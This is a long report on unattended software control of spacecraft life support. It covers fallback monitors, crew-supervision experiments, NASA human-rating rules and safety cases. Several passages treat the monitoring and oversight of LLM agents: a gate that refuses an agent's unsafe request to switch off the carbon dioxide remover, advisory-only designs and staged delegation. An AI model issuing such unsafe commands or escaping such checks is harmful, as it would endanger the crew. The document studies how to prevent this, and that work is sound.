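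None of the reported CASE tests covers the loss of a whole computer. The designers still had to record how much memory and processing power each program needs, so that the managers could move programs from a failed computer to one with enough capacity.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Runtime assurance limits the effects of errors in the main controller. A monitor compares readings with fixed limits and switches to a fallback controller when a reading crosses one. The main controller can then be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument rests mostly on the monitor and the fallback, which are small enough to check thoroughly.

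Frank's *An Intelligent Agent for Autonomous Lunar Exploration* describes a simulated lunar lander from NASA Ames with a similar separation. The planner and other AI programs were kept apart from conventional flight software, which handled anything that had to happen within seconds. The AI programs sent regular "heartbeat" messages to a simple monitor. When Frank's group simulated a failure of the program that carried out plans, the monitor detected the missing heartbeats and sent a restart message. Heartbeats show that a program is running but not that its commands are sensible, so a life-support monitor also has to check the air.

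The switching limit has to sit below the level that would harm the crew, because the air keeps getting worse while the fallback takes effect. Let L be the level that the cabin must not exceed, e the largest sensor error, r the fastest rate at which carbon dioxide can rise, and t the time from the limit being crossed to the fallback working fully. The monitor should switch at

S = L − e − rt.

For the 90-cubic-metre cabin, let L be NASA's 3 mmHg, treated for simplicity as a ceiling instead of an hourly average. Assume a sensor error of 0.3 mmHg and a spare remover that needs half an hour to detect the problem and start up. With one of the four people exercising hard, carbon dioxide can rise by about 2 mmHg an hour if removal stops. The switching limit is then

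3 − 0.3 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.7 mmHg.

If all four exercised at once, the rate would be about 5.8 mmHg an hour and the formula would give a limit below zero, so no switching limit would be safe. The designers would then need a faster spare, a larger cabin or a rule against exercising together.

The limit can also be too low. If the cabin normally sits at 2 mmHg of carbon dioxide, a monitor set to 1.7 mmHg will never let the main controller run. Designers can lower the cabin's normal level or let the limit depend on what the crew is doing. With everyone asleep, carbon dioxide rises by only about 0.5 mmHg an hour, so the limit could be about 2.45 mmHg. The monitor would then need a reliable way to detect that everyone was asleep. It should also hand control back only when the level has dropped well below the limit. Otherwise the two controllers could swap places every few minutes and wear out the equipment.

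A bad sensor undermines all of this. Suppose removal stops while one person is exercising and the monitor is set to 1.7 mmHg:

| Carbon dioxide sensor | Real level when the fallback starts | Highest real level |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate to 0.3 mmHg | 2.0 mmHg at most | 3.0 mmHg |
| Reads 1 mmHg too low | 2.7 mmHg | 3.7 mmHg |
| Stuck at 1.2 mmHg | It never starts | Keeps rising |
| Reads 1 mmHg too high | 0.7 mmHg | 1.7 mmHg, but the fallback also starts when nothing is wrong |

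A stuck sensor is the worst case for a monitor, and if the main controller uses the same sensor, both fail together. A monitor can use the middle value of three sensors, which tolerates one bad reading but not two that drift the same way. It can also look for the small fluctuations that a working sensor normally shows. In the dormant habitat test, the software treated a reading that had not changed for many cycles as unreliable and marked any test that used it as "unknown".

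For a crewed cabin, the designers must decide what the monitor does when its result is "unknown". If it waits for good data, a dead sensor disables the protection. Starting the spare remover is safer, and does little harm if the air was fine. Other fallback actions are more disruptive. The response to the false ammonia alarm of 2015 left half the power loads in three modules off for days. A monitor should therefore need less evidence to start a spare fan than to shut down a cooling loop.

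For a learned controller, the monitor can check each command before it takes effect instead of waiting for the air to get worse. It calculates what would happen if the command went ahead and the fallback then had to take over. Suppose the cabin is at 1 mmHg and an LLM agent asks to switch off the remover for an hour to save power. With the same figures, the level could reach

1 + 0.3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.3 mmHg,

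so the monitor refuses. A pause of 15 minutes would give 2.8 mmHg, and the monitor allows it. This check depends on the calculated rates being high enough. A monitor that assumed a sleeping crew would approve the hour.

ASTREA (2025), ARIA (2026) and the 2026 prototype for ammonia leaks take the simpler approach of not letting the language model control equipment directly. This limits the harm from a bad suggestion but does not keep the physical system within its limits. ASTREA's processor still exceeded its temperature limit in orbit, and it would have needed a fallback in a job where that mattered.

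The fallback controller also has to work when the monitor switches to it. One that has sat idle for two years may have a seized valve or a dead battery, so the crew or the software should run it regularly. By the 3/T formula, engineers would need 3,000 handovers without a failure to show that it fails no more than once in 1,000. At an hour per handover on a test rig, this would take about four months, whereas testing the whole system would take centuries. The fallback cannot repair equipment, so if both removers are broken, carbon dioxide will keep rising even after a correct handover until someone fixes one of them.

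## Experiments on crews who supervise automation

A fallback controller can start a spare carbon dioxide remover, but a person has to repair the broken one. If the system was running unattended, that person was asleep or busy elsewhere when the fault began. They have to notice the fault, work out its cause, and then operate equipment that software normally runs.

In the 90-cubic-metre habitat of the LLM trial, carbon dioxide would take about nine hours after a complete stoppage to reach a level that might impair thinking, so someone who checked the panel every six hours would look at it at least three hours before then. Experiments with crews give some idea of what people could do in that time, though researchers staged the faults in most of them.

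### Why better software can leave a crew less safe

Schreckenghost and colleagues met this problem with their software 3T, which had cut engineers' console time by more than 80 per cent. In 2002 they warned that an engineer who takes little part in daily operation may know less about what the equipment is doing and may lose, for lack of practice, the skill of handling anomalies.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells designers in its design standard for automation to give users an active role however much the system does by itself. It warns that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that less involvement may slow their response in an emergency and eventually cause them to lose knowledge and skill. The research it cites dates from 1988 to 2001, and much of it concerned pilots and air traffic controllers, who spend whole shifts at their controls, far longer than a habitat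 crew would.

Suppose, as before, that a 900-day mission brings ten serious faults. Four people sharing them equally would each handle about one a year. If software handled nine of the ten, the whole crew would handle only one during the mission, and it would probably be a hard one.

The effect on safety depends on two numbers. Let q be the share of faults that the software mishandles, and s the share of those that the crew puts right in time. The share of faults that end in disaster is

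q(1 − s).

If the software mishandles one fault in 100 and a practised crew rescues 90 per cent of those, one fault in 1,000 goes uncorrected (0.01 × 0.1). That is the rate the 1 per cent target for the Mars mission allows. If engineers halve the software's errors but the crew, with less practice, rescues only half, one fault in 400 goes uncorrected (0.005 × 0.5). The mission is then two and a half times as dangerous, even though the software makes fewer errors.

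These figures are invented, and the effect has a limit. Software that mishandled only one fault in 1,000 would meet the target even if the crew never corrected its mistakes. The dilemma applies to software that is good enough to leave people idle but still needs them occasionally.

### Awareness while the software works

Schreckenghost, Billman and Milam studied partly automated procedures in HERA (Human Exploration Research Analog), a NASA habitat on the ground where volunteers live as if on a space mission. According to TRACLabs' *Habitat Automation*, crews of four completed four two-week missions over eight months, following the daily work schedule of a trip to a near-Earth asteroid. The crews used PRIDE, the procedure software in CASE, to run simulated equipment for carbon dioxide removal, cooling and power.

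When PRIDE carried out some of the steps, crew members had time for other tasks. They made few errors when they did every step by hand, and fewer with automation. TRACLabs reports the direction of these differences but not their size. The results also don't show whether anyone would have noticed PRIDE doing the wrong thing, and crew members who use the saved time for another job are no longer watching it.

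In a later experiment, reported in *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload* (2023), Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues had 27 people work through scenarios in a simulated planetary habitat under three arrangements. The participants did everything themselves in one, shared the steps of a procedure with the software in another, and supervised while the software did the work in the third. To test awareness directly, the researchers asked questions about the situation and recorded how quickly and accurately people answered.

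The researchers expected more automation to reduce both workload and awareness. Workload fell, and was lowest when people supervised the automation, but neither the speed nor the accuracy of participants' answers differed significantly between the arrangements. About 93 per cent of participants preferred having some automation, and 56 per cent liked shared work best.

This is some of the best evidence that supervising doesn't have to reduce awareness, but the experiment had only 27 participants. If each of them tried all three arrangements, as their preferences suggest, the experiment would probably have detected a drop in awareness of about half the normal variation in scores, and would often have missed a smaller one. The participants were also already supervising when they answered, whereas someone who returns to the panel after six hours has to rebuild their picture of the habitat from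 nothing.

TRACLabs' PRIDE software marks each completed step on the screen in the same way whether a person or the software carried it out, so anyone reading along can follow easily. But its engineers wrote in *Procedure Automation* (Schreckenghost, Bell and colleagues, 2018) that the display was meant for people monitoring the automation action by action, and that someone doing other work at the same time would need a new kind of display that kept them informed without constant watching.

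Even people who are actively operating a machine can lose track of what is happening. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports tests from 2013 in which three astronauts operated robots remotely. Questionnaires measured whether they perceived what was happening, understood it and could project what would come next. Each astronaut did all three more than 67 per cent of the time, which the researchers considered a high level, but may have been missing at least one of them for up to a third of the time.

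### Diagnosis without quick help from Earth

After a crew notices a fault, it still has to find the cause, which is harder far from Earth. NASA tested crews under simulated signal delay, staging equipment failures and medical emergencies. Workload generally rose with the delay, and planning and fault management software reduced it. But these crews still had flight controllers to help them, and the delay never exceeded 300 seconds.

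The seven-month trial on the International Space Station that Frank describes came closer to leaving astronauts on their own. On 22 occasions they used advisory software to manage the water-quality analyser and a set of non-critical laptops. This was real equipment, but the crew's air supply did not depend on it. The 88 per cent success rate covers only the analyser, the one system for which the researchers knew the right answer. If each occasion counts as one success or failure, 88 per cent of so few occasions means one or two failures. A record that short is consistent with a true failure rate as low as 2 per cent or as high as 35 per cent.

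Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested Daphne-AT, an assistant designed to help crews diagnose life support faults. It reads live data from the equipment, warns the crew when a value leaves its normal range, suggests causes and finds the repair procedure. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) gave it to 12 people with a science or engineering background, aged about 25 on average. Each did one session with Daphne-AT and one without. In each session they worked in a 3D computer model of HERA and had to deal with five staged faults, such as a failed carbon dioxide remover, by following HERA's own repair procedures.

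| Average per session | Without Daphne | With Daphne |
|---|---|---|
| Faults diagnosed and resolved, out of five | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Mental workload (higher means harder) | 66 | 46 |
| Awareness, as rated by the participants | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The improvements in faults resolved and in workload were both well beyond chance. The gain in awareness fell just short of statistical significance.

Participants left 18 per cent of the faults unresolved with the help and 46 per cent without it. If a crew resolved only 82 per cent of the faults its software mishandled, the earlier figure of one in 1,000 would become about one in 560. At 54 per cent, it would be about one in 220. Astronauts would have far more training than these participants, but the faults a good controller leaves to them might be harder than the ones in the test.

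The team then moved to HERA. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first mission, from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six staged faults, three with Daphne and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, three of them with Daphne. The team reported significant improvements in all results available at that stage.

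The earlier benefit did not appear in HERA, where Daphne made no significant difference to how long participants took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Texas A&M counts eight crews of four, while *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) gives results for four missions and 16 people. Each mission lasted 45 days. Daniel Selva, who leads the research, attributed part of the difference from the earlier result to the training and experience of the HERA participants, who were NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals. They had also had more time with Daphne and more chances to solve faults.

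If Selva is right, practice may have given the professionals some of the help that Daphne gave the students, which would be good news for crews that train. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of the professionals' engineering background. Participants who know that a session is about faults are expecting one, so these trials show little about how soon a crew would notice a fault after 40 quiet days.

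### When the advice is wrong

Daphne's answers come mostly from a database of several hundred linked facts about components, faults and procedures, and its developers took most of those facts from procedures used in HERA. The laboratory team also designed the experiment's faults around HERA's equipment. Daphne therefore probably had the right answer available most of the time, and a person who accepted every suggestion would have scored well.

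More than 70 per cent of the laboratory participants considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy. Josan later compared scores on a standard survey of trust in automation:

- 30.7 for the laboratory group
- 26.0 for people working alone in HERA
- 30.6 for people working in groups in HERA

Each average has a standard error of about 3, so the differences may well be chance.

Trust in an assistant helps only if it matches how often the advice is right, and a survey can't show whether it does. An experiment could test this by having the assistant give a wrong diagnosis without warning and counting how many people act on it. It would need many participants, because if 16 people each received one wrong diagnosis and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

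Tests of language models with crews are at an earlier stage. The French space agency CNES has built an assistant called AMAIA (previously AI4U), which sends simple requests to a fast program and harder ones to an LLM agent. Baron, Marche and colleagues (2025), in *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations*, report that six people used it during a month at the Mars Desert Research Station, where they could contact mission support only in a short daily window. The crew praised the chat interface as clear, responsive and easy to use, but the researchers had not yet formally measured the assistant's accuracy.

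An AI assistant's accuracy may also vary with the kind of question. In *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, tested language models on more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks. The models were strong at retrieving procedures but much weaker at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. Newer models may have closed some of that gap. While it lasts, a crew that gets correct answers to routine questions for months will have good reason to trust the assistant, and will then ask it about an emergency, where it is less reliable.

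Relying on automation can also reduce learning. Daphne, which began as a tool for designing satellite missions, helped people produce better designs, but its developers worried that users might learn less about the task.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues tried to limit blind acceptance in their prototype for ammonia alarms. When the most likely cause changes, the agent explains which observation changed it, so a crew member who knows the observation was wrong can object. They have suggested testing this with crews in one of NASA's mock Mars habitats and measuring diagnostic accuracy, trust and workload.

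### Summaries, drills and partial takeover

The 3T engineers' first remedy for lost awareness was a good summary. A person who looks in three or four times a day misses almost everything, so the software has to save it. Schreckenghost and colleagues wanted the summary to show trends in how much air and water the equipment made and used, what each automatic action was meant to do and what it did, and any faults and the steps taken to fix them. They also wanted it to use the engineers' own terms, such as "blower valve" instead of "v0102". Without alerts, engineers had to interrupt other work to check whether anything had happened. The engineers liked the remote displays and asked for more than the team could afford to build, but nobody compared their performance with and without the displays.

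The layout of information affected both speed and errors in a 2014 test reported by Schreckenghost and colleagues. Eleven people carried out procedures by hand, using either PRIDE, which puts live readings and command buttons inside the procedure, or a copy of the space station's electronic procedures, which keep them on a separate display. People finished in about half the time with PRIDE and made no command errors, while all but one made errors with the station's version. Automation played no part in that result, so a crew taking over by hand should benefit from PRIDE's layout too.

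In a US Army experiment on sharing work with automation, displays that showed more of what the automation was doing raised people's workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. People with plainer displays better understood the situation and predicted what would happen next more accurately.

Drills address skill more directly. PRIDE lets a crew member do by hand a step that the software could do, so each person could start up the carbon dioxide remover manually once a month. That would give them 30 practices in 900 days, compared with two or three real faults. It would take some time and, judging by the HERA missions, lead to a few more errors. It would also exercise only the normal procedure, so practising diagnosis would require staged faults, which the crew could run on an onboard simulator without touching the real equipment. Selva's explanation of the HERA result supports drills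 of this kind, but none of these experiments measured how quickly the skill fades or how often a crew would need to refresh it.

The crew could also practise by helping the software build its plans. Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues argue in *Activity Planning for Long Duration Space Missions* that this teaches people how planning works and leaves them better prepared to change a plan quickly when something unexpected happens. That is plausible, but they report no test of it.

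The third reply is adjustable autonomy, in which people and software share control and can shift work between them during operation. Schreckenghost and colleagues built it into 3T, which kept monitoring while an engineer worked by hand. PRIDE similarly lets people and software divide the steps of a procedure. After replacing a sensor, for example, an astronaut can do the steps that use it by hand, to check that the new one behaves as expected, and leave the rest to the software. This gives the astronaut practice on real equipment and confines the risk to one part of it. CASE's user, who approves a whole plan with one click, gets no such practice.

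The 3T engineers used adjustable autonomy for months, which shows it is workable. The 2023 experiment found that shared work was popular and less tiring than doing everything by hand, but it did not show that sharing kept people more aware than supervising. It also did not test whether participants could rescue a failing system afterwards.

In the Army experiment, people who chose when to hand over control kept a much better understanding of the situation through the handover. An astronaut woken by an alarm to take over the carbon dioxide remover would lack the advantage they would have when taking over for a monthly check, so some of the drills should come without warning.

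## The safety case for unattended life support

Monthly drills, a proof about a small gate program and sixteen months of water recovery are all relevant to unattended life support, but none of them alone shows that it is safe. A safety case connects such evidence to a claim that states what is safe, for which use and in which conditions. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they establish it. Evidence such as test records, calculations and flight history directly supports the smallest claims.

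A safety case might claim that control software will keep carbon dioxide from impairing a crew of four on a 900-day mission. Engineers might argue that carbon dioxide can reach a harmful level only if the main remover stops and the spare fails to start, and that this combination is rare enough. Records of handover tests are evidence of how reliably the spare starts, and a wiring inspection is evidence that one fault cannot stop both machines.

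Writing the case out like this helps a reviewer find a bad step. CASE ran a simulated base for four hours without losing anyone. A reviewer can accept that fact, for example, and still reject the mistaken step from it to a claim about real air over hundreds of days.

### What NASA asks of crewed craft

NASA certifies crewed spacecraft through a process called human rating. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the agency's rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit, though the Orion capsule and its rocket have separate rules. A certificate covers a design only for defined reference missions, so approval for a month on the Moon would not extend to two years on Mars.

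NASA also limits the probability of losing the crew, and engineers estimate that probability for each design. Bayt warns that the estimates rest on assumptions, and that meeting the limit is only one part of the safety case. A senior official has to accept the remaining risk.

Several of the rules bear directly on life support software:

| NASA's requirement | What it could mean for carbon dioxide removal |
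|---|---|
| Survive at least one failure that could otherwise be catastrophic | A second way to clean the air |
| Do so without emergency equipment | Masks do not count as the second way |
| Tolerate one mistaken action by an operator, even after a system failure | A wrong tap on the panel cannot switch off the last working remover |
| Limit the harm from hazardous behaviour of critical software | A fallback controller, or a gate that blocks dangerous commands |
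| Alert the crew to faults wherever they are, in time to act | An alarm in the sleeping quarters as well as at the panel |
| Let the crew override high-level automation, unless the switch would itself be catastrophic | A manual control for each remover |
| Keep vital functions running without contact with Earth | No step that needs Houston's approval |

NASA once asked for systems that could tolerate two failures. Since 2008 the minimum has been one, and engineers use the safety analysis to decide whether a system needs to tolerate more. The hull is exempt because a craft cannot carry a second one, but designers must build it to approved standards and safety margins.

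The rule in the last row of the table forbids dependence on Earth but does not require software that can run alone while the crew sleeps. *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) defines "autonomous" as able to operate without any help from Earth, and "automated" as under automatic instead of human control. A habitat whose crew turned every valve by hand would be fully autonomous in this sense.

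NASA's standard on crew health and human factors includes rules on automation itself. The agency added 14 requirements on automation in September 2023, according to the change log in the latest revision (NASA, 2026). They include showing the crew what the automation is doing, letting the crew override it and shut it down, recovering when it fails, providing a safe mode, and telling the crew about the limitations of a decision aid. NASA's overview of the standard lists these among the requirements for human rating. The July 2026 revision changed several rules on alerts but did not materially change those on automation.

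NASA's human-rating rules apply to software regardless of how its behaviour was produced. NASA classes any software that could cause a catastrophe as critical, so an LLM agent with authority over a valve would face the same requirement as a fixed program. Bayt concedes that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, and argues that the craft must therefore be able to limit the harm. That reasoning applies well to an LLM agent, but it does not establish how much testing the agent needs before a crew can rely on it. In the survey *Space AI*, Wang calls for common benchmarks, reliability standards and safety cases for AI in space, and lists verifying autonomous decisions as an open problem.

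For safety-critical software, NASA's software engineering handbook lists hazard reports, an analysis of the time to effect, proof that redundant paths are independent, and a link from each hazard control to a software requirement. These can serve as evidence in a safety case, but someone still has to argue that together they are enough.

### Six premises

The claim that software can safely run life support while nobody watches needs at least these premises:

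1. Engineers know the hazards.
2. The controller keeps the cabin within limits, or a fallback takes over.
3. Any failure leaves time to act.
4. The crew will notice a failure and can take over.
5. The evidence covers the mission's length and conditions.
6. Software updates do not void that evidence.

If engineers put the chance that each of the argument's six premises is false at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one is false is between 5 and 30 per cent. It is 30 per cent if no two premises can be false together, and 5 per cent if they can only be false all together, because of one shared mistake. The crew may survive a false premise, but the argument no longer guarantees that they will.

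**Known hazards.** Engineers rarely know every cause of failure in advance. Four weeks of testing did not reveal that damp connector pins could switch off all six channels of the space station's Russian computers. But the premise only has to cover the conditions that kill a crew, which are far fewer than the causes: too little pressure or oxygen, too much carbon dioxide, extreme temperature, fire and poison. A monitor can respond to rising carbon dioxide without identifying the cause. In Biosphere 2, the operators could measure the falling oxygen and add more, whatever was consuming it. Poisons are the hardest to cover, because a monitor detects only the chemicals it has sensors for.

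The premise about limits and fallbacks has the best technical support. Engineers can prove that a gate program blocks a forbidden command and can test a simple fallback thousands of times. Bayt describes the case that worries NASA most, in which several computers run the same program, meet the same unexpected condition and fail together. The preferred protection is a backup that works differently. If that is impractical, designers may rely on restarting the software before harm occurs, or justify accepting the risk.

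Restarting the program is a reasonable response to rising carbon dioxide, since a restart takes minutes and the air takes hours to become harmful, but it is a poor response to a toxic leak. The restarted program must also find out what the equipment is doing, which CASE's planner could not do. A fallback that reads the same stuck sensor as the main controller will never start.

The premise that there is time to act is usually true for problems with carbon dioxide, oxygen and water, though the margin varies widely. It is false for a large hole in the hull and may be false for an ammonia leak. The safety case therefore has to treat hazards separately, relying on strong structures and immediate automatic responses for the fast ones and allowing people to help with the slow ones.

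NASA (2023) says in its advice on failure-tolerant avionics that designers must demonstrate, as far as possible, that the crew can recover a system after it fails. In a laboratory trial, people using the Daphne assistant resolved most of the staged faults, which is partial evidence that crews can do this. But the participants were expecting faults, and the trial did not measure how well someone just woken at 3 a.m., after two uneventful years, would diagnose one. An alarm can detect a fault and a fallback can give the crew more time, but repairs such as replacing a broken pump still require people.

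The weakest premise concerns the length and conditions of past runs. 3T ran a water plant for sixteen months, but engineers kept changing its software and no crew depended on the water. The space station has had constant support from the ground, and the language models in Habdank's trial ran only a simulated habitat. No run has kept one version of the software in control of real equipment, with a crew depending on it and no outside help, for anything like 900 days. Showing that the whole system meets the 1 per cent target would take centuries of failure-free testing.

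The other premises also depend on this one. A better design cannot make up for missing operating experience. Engineers learned about clogged tubes and corroded pins by running equipment for a long time, and only a long test can show whether a crew stays alert.

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing they need by basing the safety argument on the fallback instead of the main controller, because 3,000 handovers to the fallback can be tested in months. For slow failures, Bayt mentions "fleet leader" testing, in which one unit is used more than any other so that ageing problems appear there first. If engineers started a ground copy of a Mars habitat a year before launch, a deposit that takes eight months to block a pipe would do so on the ground four months before the crew left. One that takes two years would block the ground pipe a year into the mission, leaving a year to find a remedy using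 only the parts on board. The copy would miss problems that depend on weightlessness, such as the extra calcium that clogged the station's urine processor.

**Software updates.** Bayt requires managers to review the certificate before each crewed mission and to assess any change that takes the craft outside what it covers. This works well for a craft that returns between flights, but a habitat on a 900-day mission may need new software long after its last readiness review. Refusing all updates can also cause problems, because machines change as they age, as those in the Houston water plant did.

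It is safer to freeze the monitor, the gate and the fallback, and to allow changes only in the planner or language model above them. The proof about the gate then still holds after any update, but evidence about the crew may not. If the new model makes different mistakes from the old one, the crew's sense of when to doubt it will be out of date.

### Carbon dioxide and the gap between checks

The premise about time depends on details of the cabin. In the 90-cubic-metre habitat from the language-model trial, for example, with four people aboard, carbon dioxide rises by about 0.8 mmHg an hour if removal stops. Starting from clean air, it takes a little over nine hours to reach 7.5 mmHg, about the level at which thinking may suffer.

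A person who checks the panel three times a day looks every eight hours. If the remover stops just after a check, the next one finds the air at 6.4 mmHg, with about 80 minutes left. With four checks a day, the worst case is 4.8 mmHg and a little over three hours left. Let C be the gap between checks, R the time needed to restore removal once someone has noticed, and M the margin before harm. Checks alone catch every failure in time only if

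C + R ≤ M.

With M at 9.3 hours, checks every eight hours work if someone can restore removal within 1.3 hours. Switching to a spare might be possible in that time, but finding and repairing a leak would probably take longer.

Real cabins start with elevated carbon dioxide. *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025) reports that the International Space Station typically has between 2.3 and 5.3 mmHg of carbon dioxide, compared with about 0.3 on Earth. The table shows the effect of starting with air like the station's, and of halving the cabin's size, which doubles the rate of rise.

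| Level when removal stops | Margin, 90 m³ | Left after a six-hour gap | Left after an eight-hour gap | Margin, 45 m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | 9.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 2.3 mmHg | 6.5 hours | 0.5 hours | none | 3.2 hours |
| 5.3 mmHg | 2.7 hours | none | none | 1.4 hours |

In the smaller cabin, neither schedule is sufficient even if the air starts clean. Checks may still catch some failures by luck. If a failure is equally likely at any moment and the crew needs two hours to restore removal, the share caught in time is

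(M − R) / C.

With a starting level of 2.3 mmHg, the figure for the larger cabin is 75 per cent with checks every six hours and 56 per cent with checks every eight. For the smaller cabin, the figures are 21 and 15 per cent respectively.

These figures assume that a person who looks at the panel sees the problem. On a station where levels from 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg are ordinary, a reading of 4 does not by itself show a fault. If removal stopped at 2.3 mmHg, the level would take 3.7 hours to leave the ordinary range. Someone who checked just before then would notice nothing wrong, and with checks every eight hours, the level would be about 11.7 mmHg by the next one. A display of the trend, or of the flow through the remover, would avoid this mistake.

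The overnight gap is less dangerous than it looks because people produce less carbon dioxide while asleep. Four sleeping people add only about 0.5 mmHg an hour, so eight hours without removal would raise the level from 2.3 to 6.2 mmHg. If the air were well mixed, they would wake with less than two hours left. If the same fault had also stopped the fans, each sleeper might be breathing much worse air than the sensor measured.

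An alarm works far better than any of these schedules. If it sounds within an hour of the failure, a crew starting at 2.3 mmHg has 5.5 hours left in the larger cabin and a little over two in the smaller one. The smaller cabin's crew therefore has almost no slack for a two-hour repair. If that cabin's air started at 5.3 mmHg, they would have less than half an hour, so only an automatic fallback would be quick enough. A pressurised rover with two people and 10 cubic metres of air would have about two hours if its air started clean, so it would also need an automatic fallback.

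The margin in this example ends when the crew's thinking may suffer, well before anyone is likely to die. Evans gives 14.9 mmHg as the highest level recorded on the space station, about twice the level used here. A safety case that relies on the crew to make the repair should still use the lower figure, because they would have to think clearly while breathing that air.

The same life-support software, with the same failure rate, could be acceptable in one cabin and dangerous in another. A claim that it can run unattended for eight hours should therefore state the cabin's volume, the number of people, the normal carbon dioxide level and the alarm the crew depends on.

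### When nobody is aboard

In a dormant habitat nobody exhales, so carbon dioxide stops rising and the remover may not need to run. The hazards are then in other systems. Water can freeze in a pipe if a heater fails, damp air can corrode connectors, and a battery can run flat. With no crew aboard to notice or repair any of this, controllers on Earth have to take their place. Bayt requires remote monitoring and control where it would prevent a catastrophe, and gives as one reason that a crew may leave part of the system empty. The rule does not require constant contact, and NASA wanted Gateway to operate for up to 21 days without any.

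For an empty habitat, engineers need to show only that it will be fit to live in when the crew arrives, or that the crew will find out in time if it is not. This is much easier to support than a claim that the air was always breathable. Before anyone sets out, controllers can restart the carbon dioxide remover by remote command and check that it works. They could release carbon dioxide from a bottle to give it something to remove. Four people exhale about 4 kg a day, so a one-day test would need only about that much gas.

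For a lunar base, testing the habitat before the crew leaves is nearly enough to show that it is safe, because the journey takes only a few days and the crew can stay in their lander if the habitat has failed. Bayt similarly allows that control of a hazard may not need to be independent of Earth if the hazard takes a long time to cause harm and a return vehicle is present. A crew going to Mars has to commit months before arrival, and a habitat that passes its test on the day they leave must still survive without repair until they arrive. Unattended control therefore matters far more on Mars.

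Lopez-Francos and colleagues propose that when a crew is aboard, any action with serious consequences should need the crew's approval. When nobody is aboard, they would let software take only reversible actions that people have approved beforehand, within limits that engineers have verified. In one of their examples, a robot photographs a faulty power connector at a lunar base and finds lunar dust in a half-seated plug. The software can then isolate that point in the network or reroute the power.

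The rule is sensible, but "reversible" has to be defined carefully. Opening a switch is easy to undo, but if the switch also powered a pipe heater, the pipe could freeze and burst in the meantime. Engineers would have to judge an action by its effects on the whole habitat for as long as it might last, which could be three weeks if contact is lost. A remover that has been idle for months may also fail to start, so dormancy moves some of the risk to the day the crew returns.

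Arrival is a good time for the first crewed test. The air is clean, which gives the crew the longest margin if the system fails. Everyone is also awake, and the craft that brought them still has its own air supply.

### How much authority to give the software

One answer is to delegate in stages. The software first recommends actions, then carries out harmless ones such as starting a spare fan, and gains more authority as its record grows. Similarly, the Houston team kept staff at the water plant overnight for two weeks before moving to checks every six hours. Bayt applies the idea to whole spacecraft, preferring to fly them without a crew first. Staging exposes common mistakes while people are still close by and lets the crew learn how the software behaves.

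Serious faults are too rare for a good record to be strong evidence of reliability. If a mission has ten serious faults and the software recommends the right action every time, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because software with that error rate would get through ten faults without a mistake one time in twenty. The controller could therefore gain more authority through months of routine work and face its first hard fault while the crew is asleep. Requiring it to pass a large set of staged faults before each increase in authority would be a better test than requiring a number of quiet months.

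No series of earlier stages can fully test the change from a crew that could intervene to one that is asleep. Engineers could test part of this change on the ground by running a sealed cabin with a crew under orders not to touch the equipment, while a safety team outside monitored the air and could step in.

*ARIA* represents a stricter position, under which a language model only advises and a person confirms every intervention. Because the model cannot issue commands, nobody needs to know how often it would issue a fatal one. Conventional controllers can still drive the valves, and separate automatic systems can still make the craft safe at once when waiting would be dangerous.

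Confirmation helps only if the person catches more errors than they add. Let w be the share of faults for which the software's advice is wrong, c the share of that wrong advice that the crew rejects and corrects in time, and m the share of correct advice that the crew rejects, misunderstands or reaches too late. With confirmation, the share of faults that go wrong is

w(1 − c) + (1 − w)m.

Without crew confirmation, the share of faults that go wrong equals the software's error rate. If the software is wrong for one fault in 100 and the crew catches half of those errors, confirmation makes things safer only if the crew mishandles fewer than about one in 200 pieces of good advice. If the crew mishandled one in 20, about 5.5 per cent of faults would go wrong instead of 1 per cent. If the software were wrong for one fault in five, confirmation by the same crew would make things safer as long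 as they mishandled fewer than one in eight pieces of good advice.

A tired crew's error rate could easily exceed one in 200. *ARIA*'s designers consider the crew too tired to find the best response unaided, yet the same crew would have to judge whether *ARIA*'s suggestion was right. NASA's rules also allow for human error by requiring a craft to survive a mistaken command even when something else has already failed.

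A rested specialist on Earth could approve a single action in good time, because a question and answer between Mars and Earth take at most 48 minutes, during which carbon dioxide in the 90-cubic-metre cabin rises by about 0.6 mmHg. But ten exchanges could take eight hours, longer than the 6.5-hour margin when carbon dioxide starts at 2.3 mmHg, and there may be no contact at all. A reasonable compromise is to let the software start a spare carbon dioxide remover at once and tell the crew afterwards, but require confirmation for actions that are slow, disruptive or hard to undo. The agent would not need approval to gather information. Lopez-Francos and colleagues separate such actions from those that alter the craft, although a request to move a robot still has to pass an automatic safety check.

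Boulanger and Jones took the most sceptical position in a 2003 paper, which Jones summarises in the 2019 history of life support automation. They argued that simple, reliable, low-level control and scheduling are adequate for life support, and that advanced control adds complexity when nobody had clearly shown that it makes the system more reliable. A low-level controller might be a thermostat-like switch, or a loop that corrects a flow in proportion to how far it is from its target. Engineers can test such a device thoroughly, and it has few ways to fail.

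Some of the evidence since then favours them. The space station still uses separate conventional controllers. In the Houston water plant, the layers that drove the pumps crashed because a server linking them to the higher layers had crashed. Large reserves also reduce the need for clever control. Jones notes that in a 1966 test with people in a sealed chamber, the chamber's own air buffered oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity. In the carbon dioxide example, doubling the cabin's volume adds more than nine hours to the margin from clean air, which is more than faster diagnosis could add and doesn't depend on the software.

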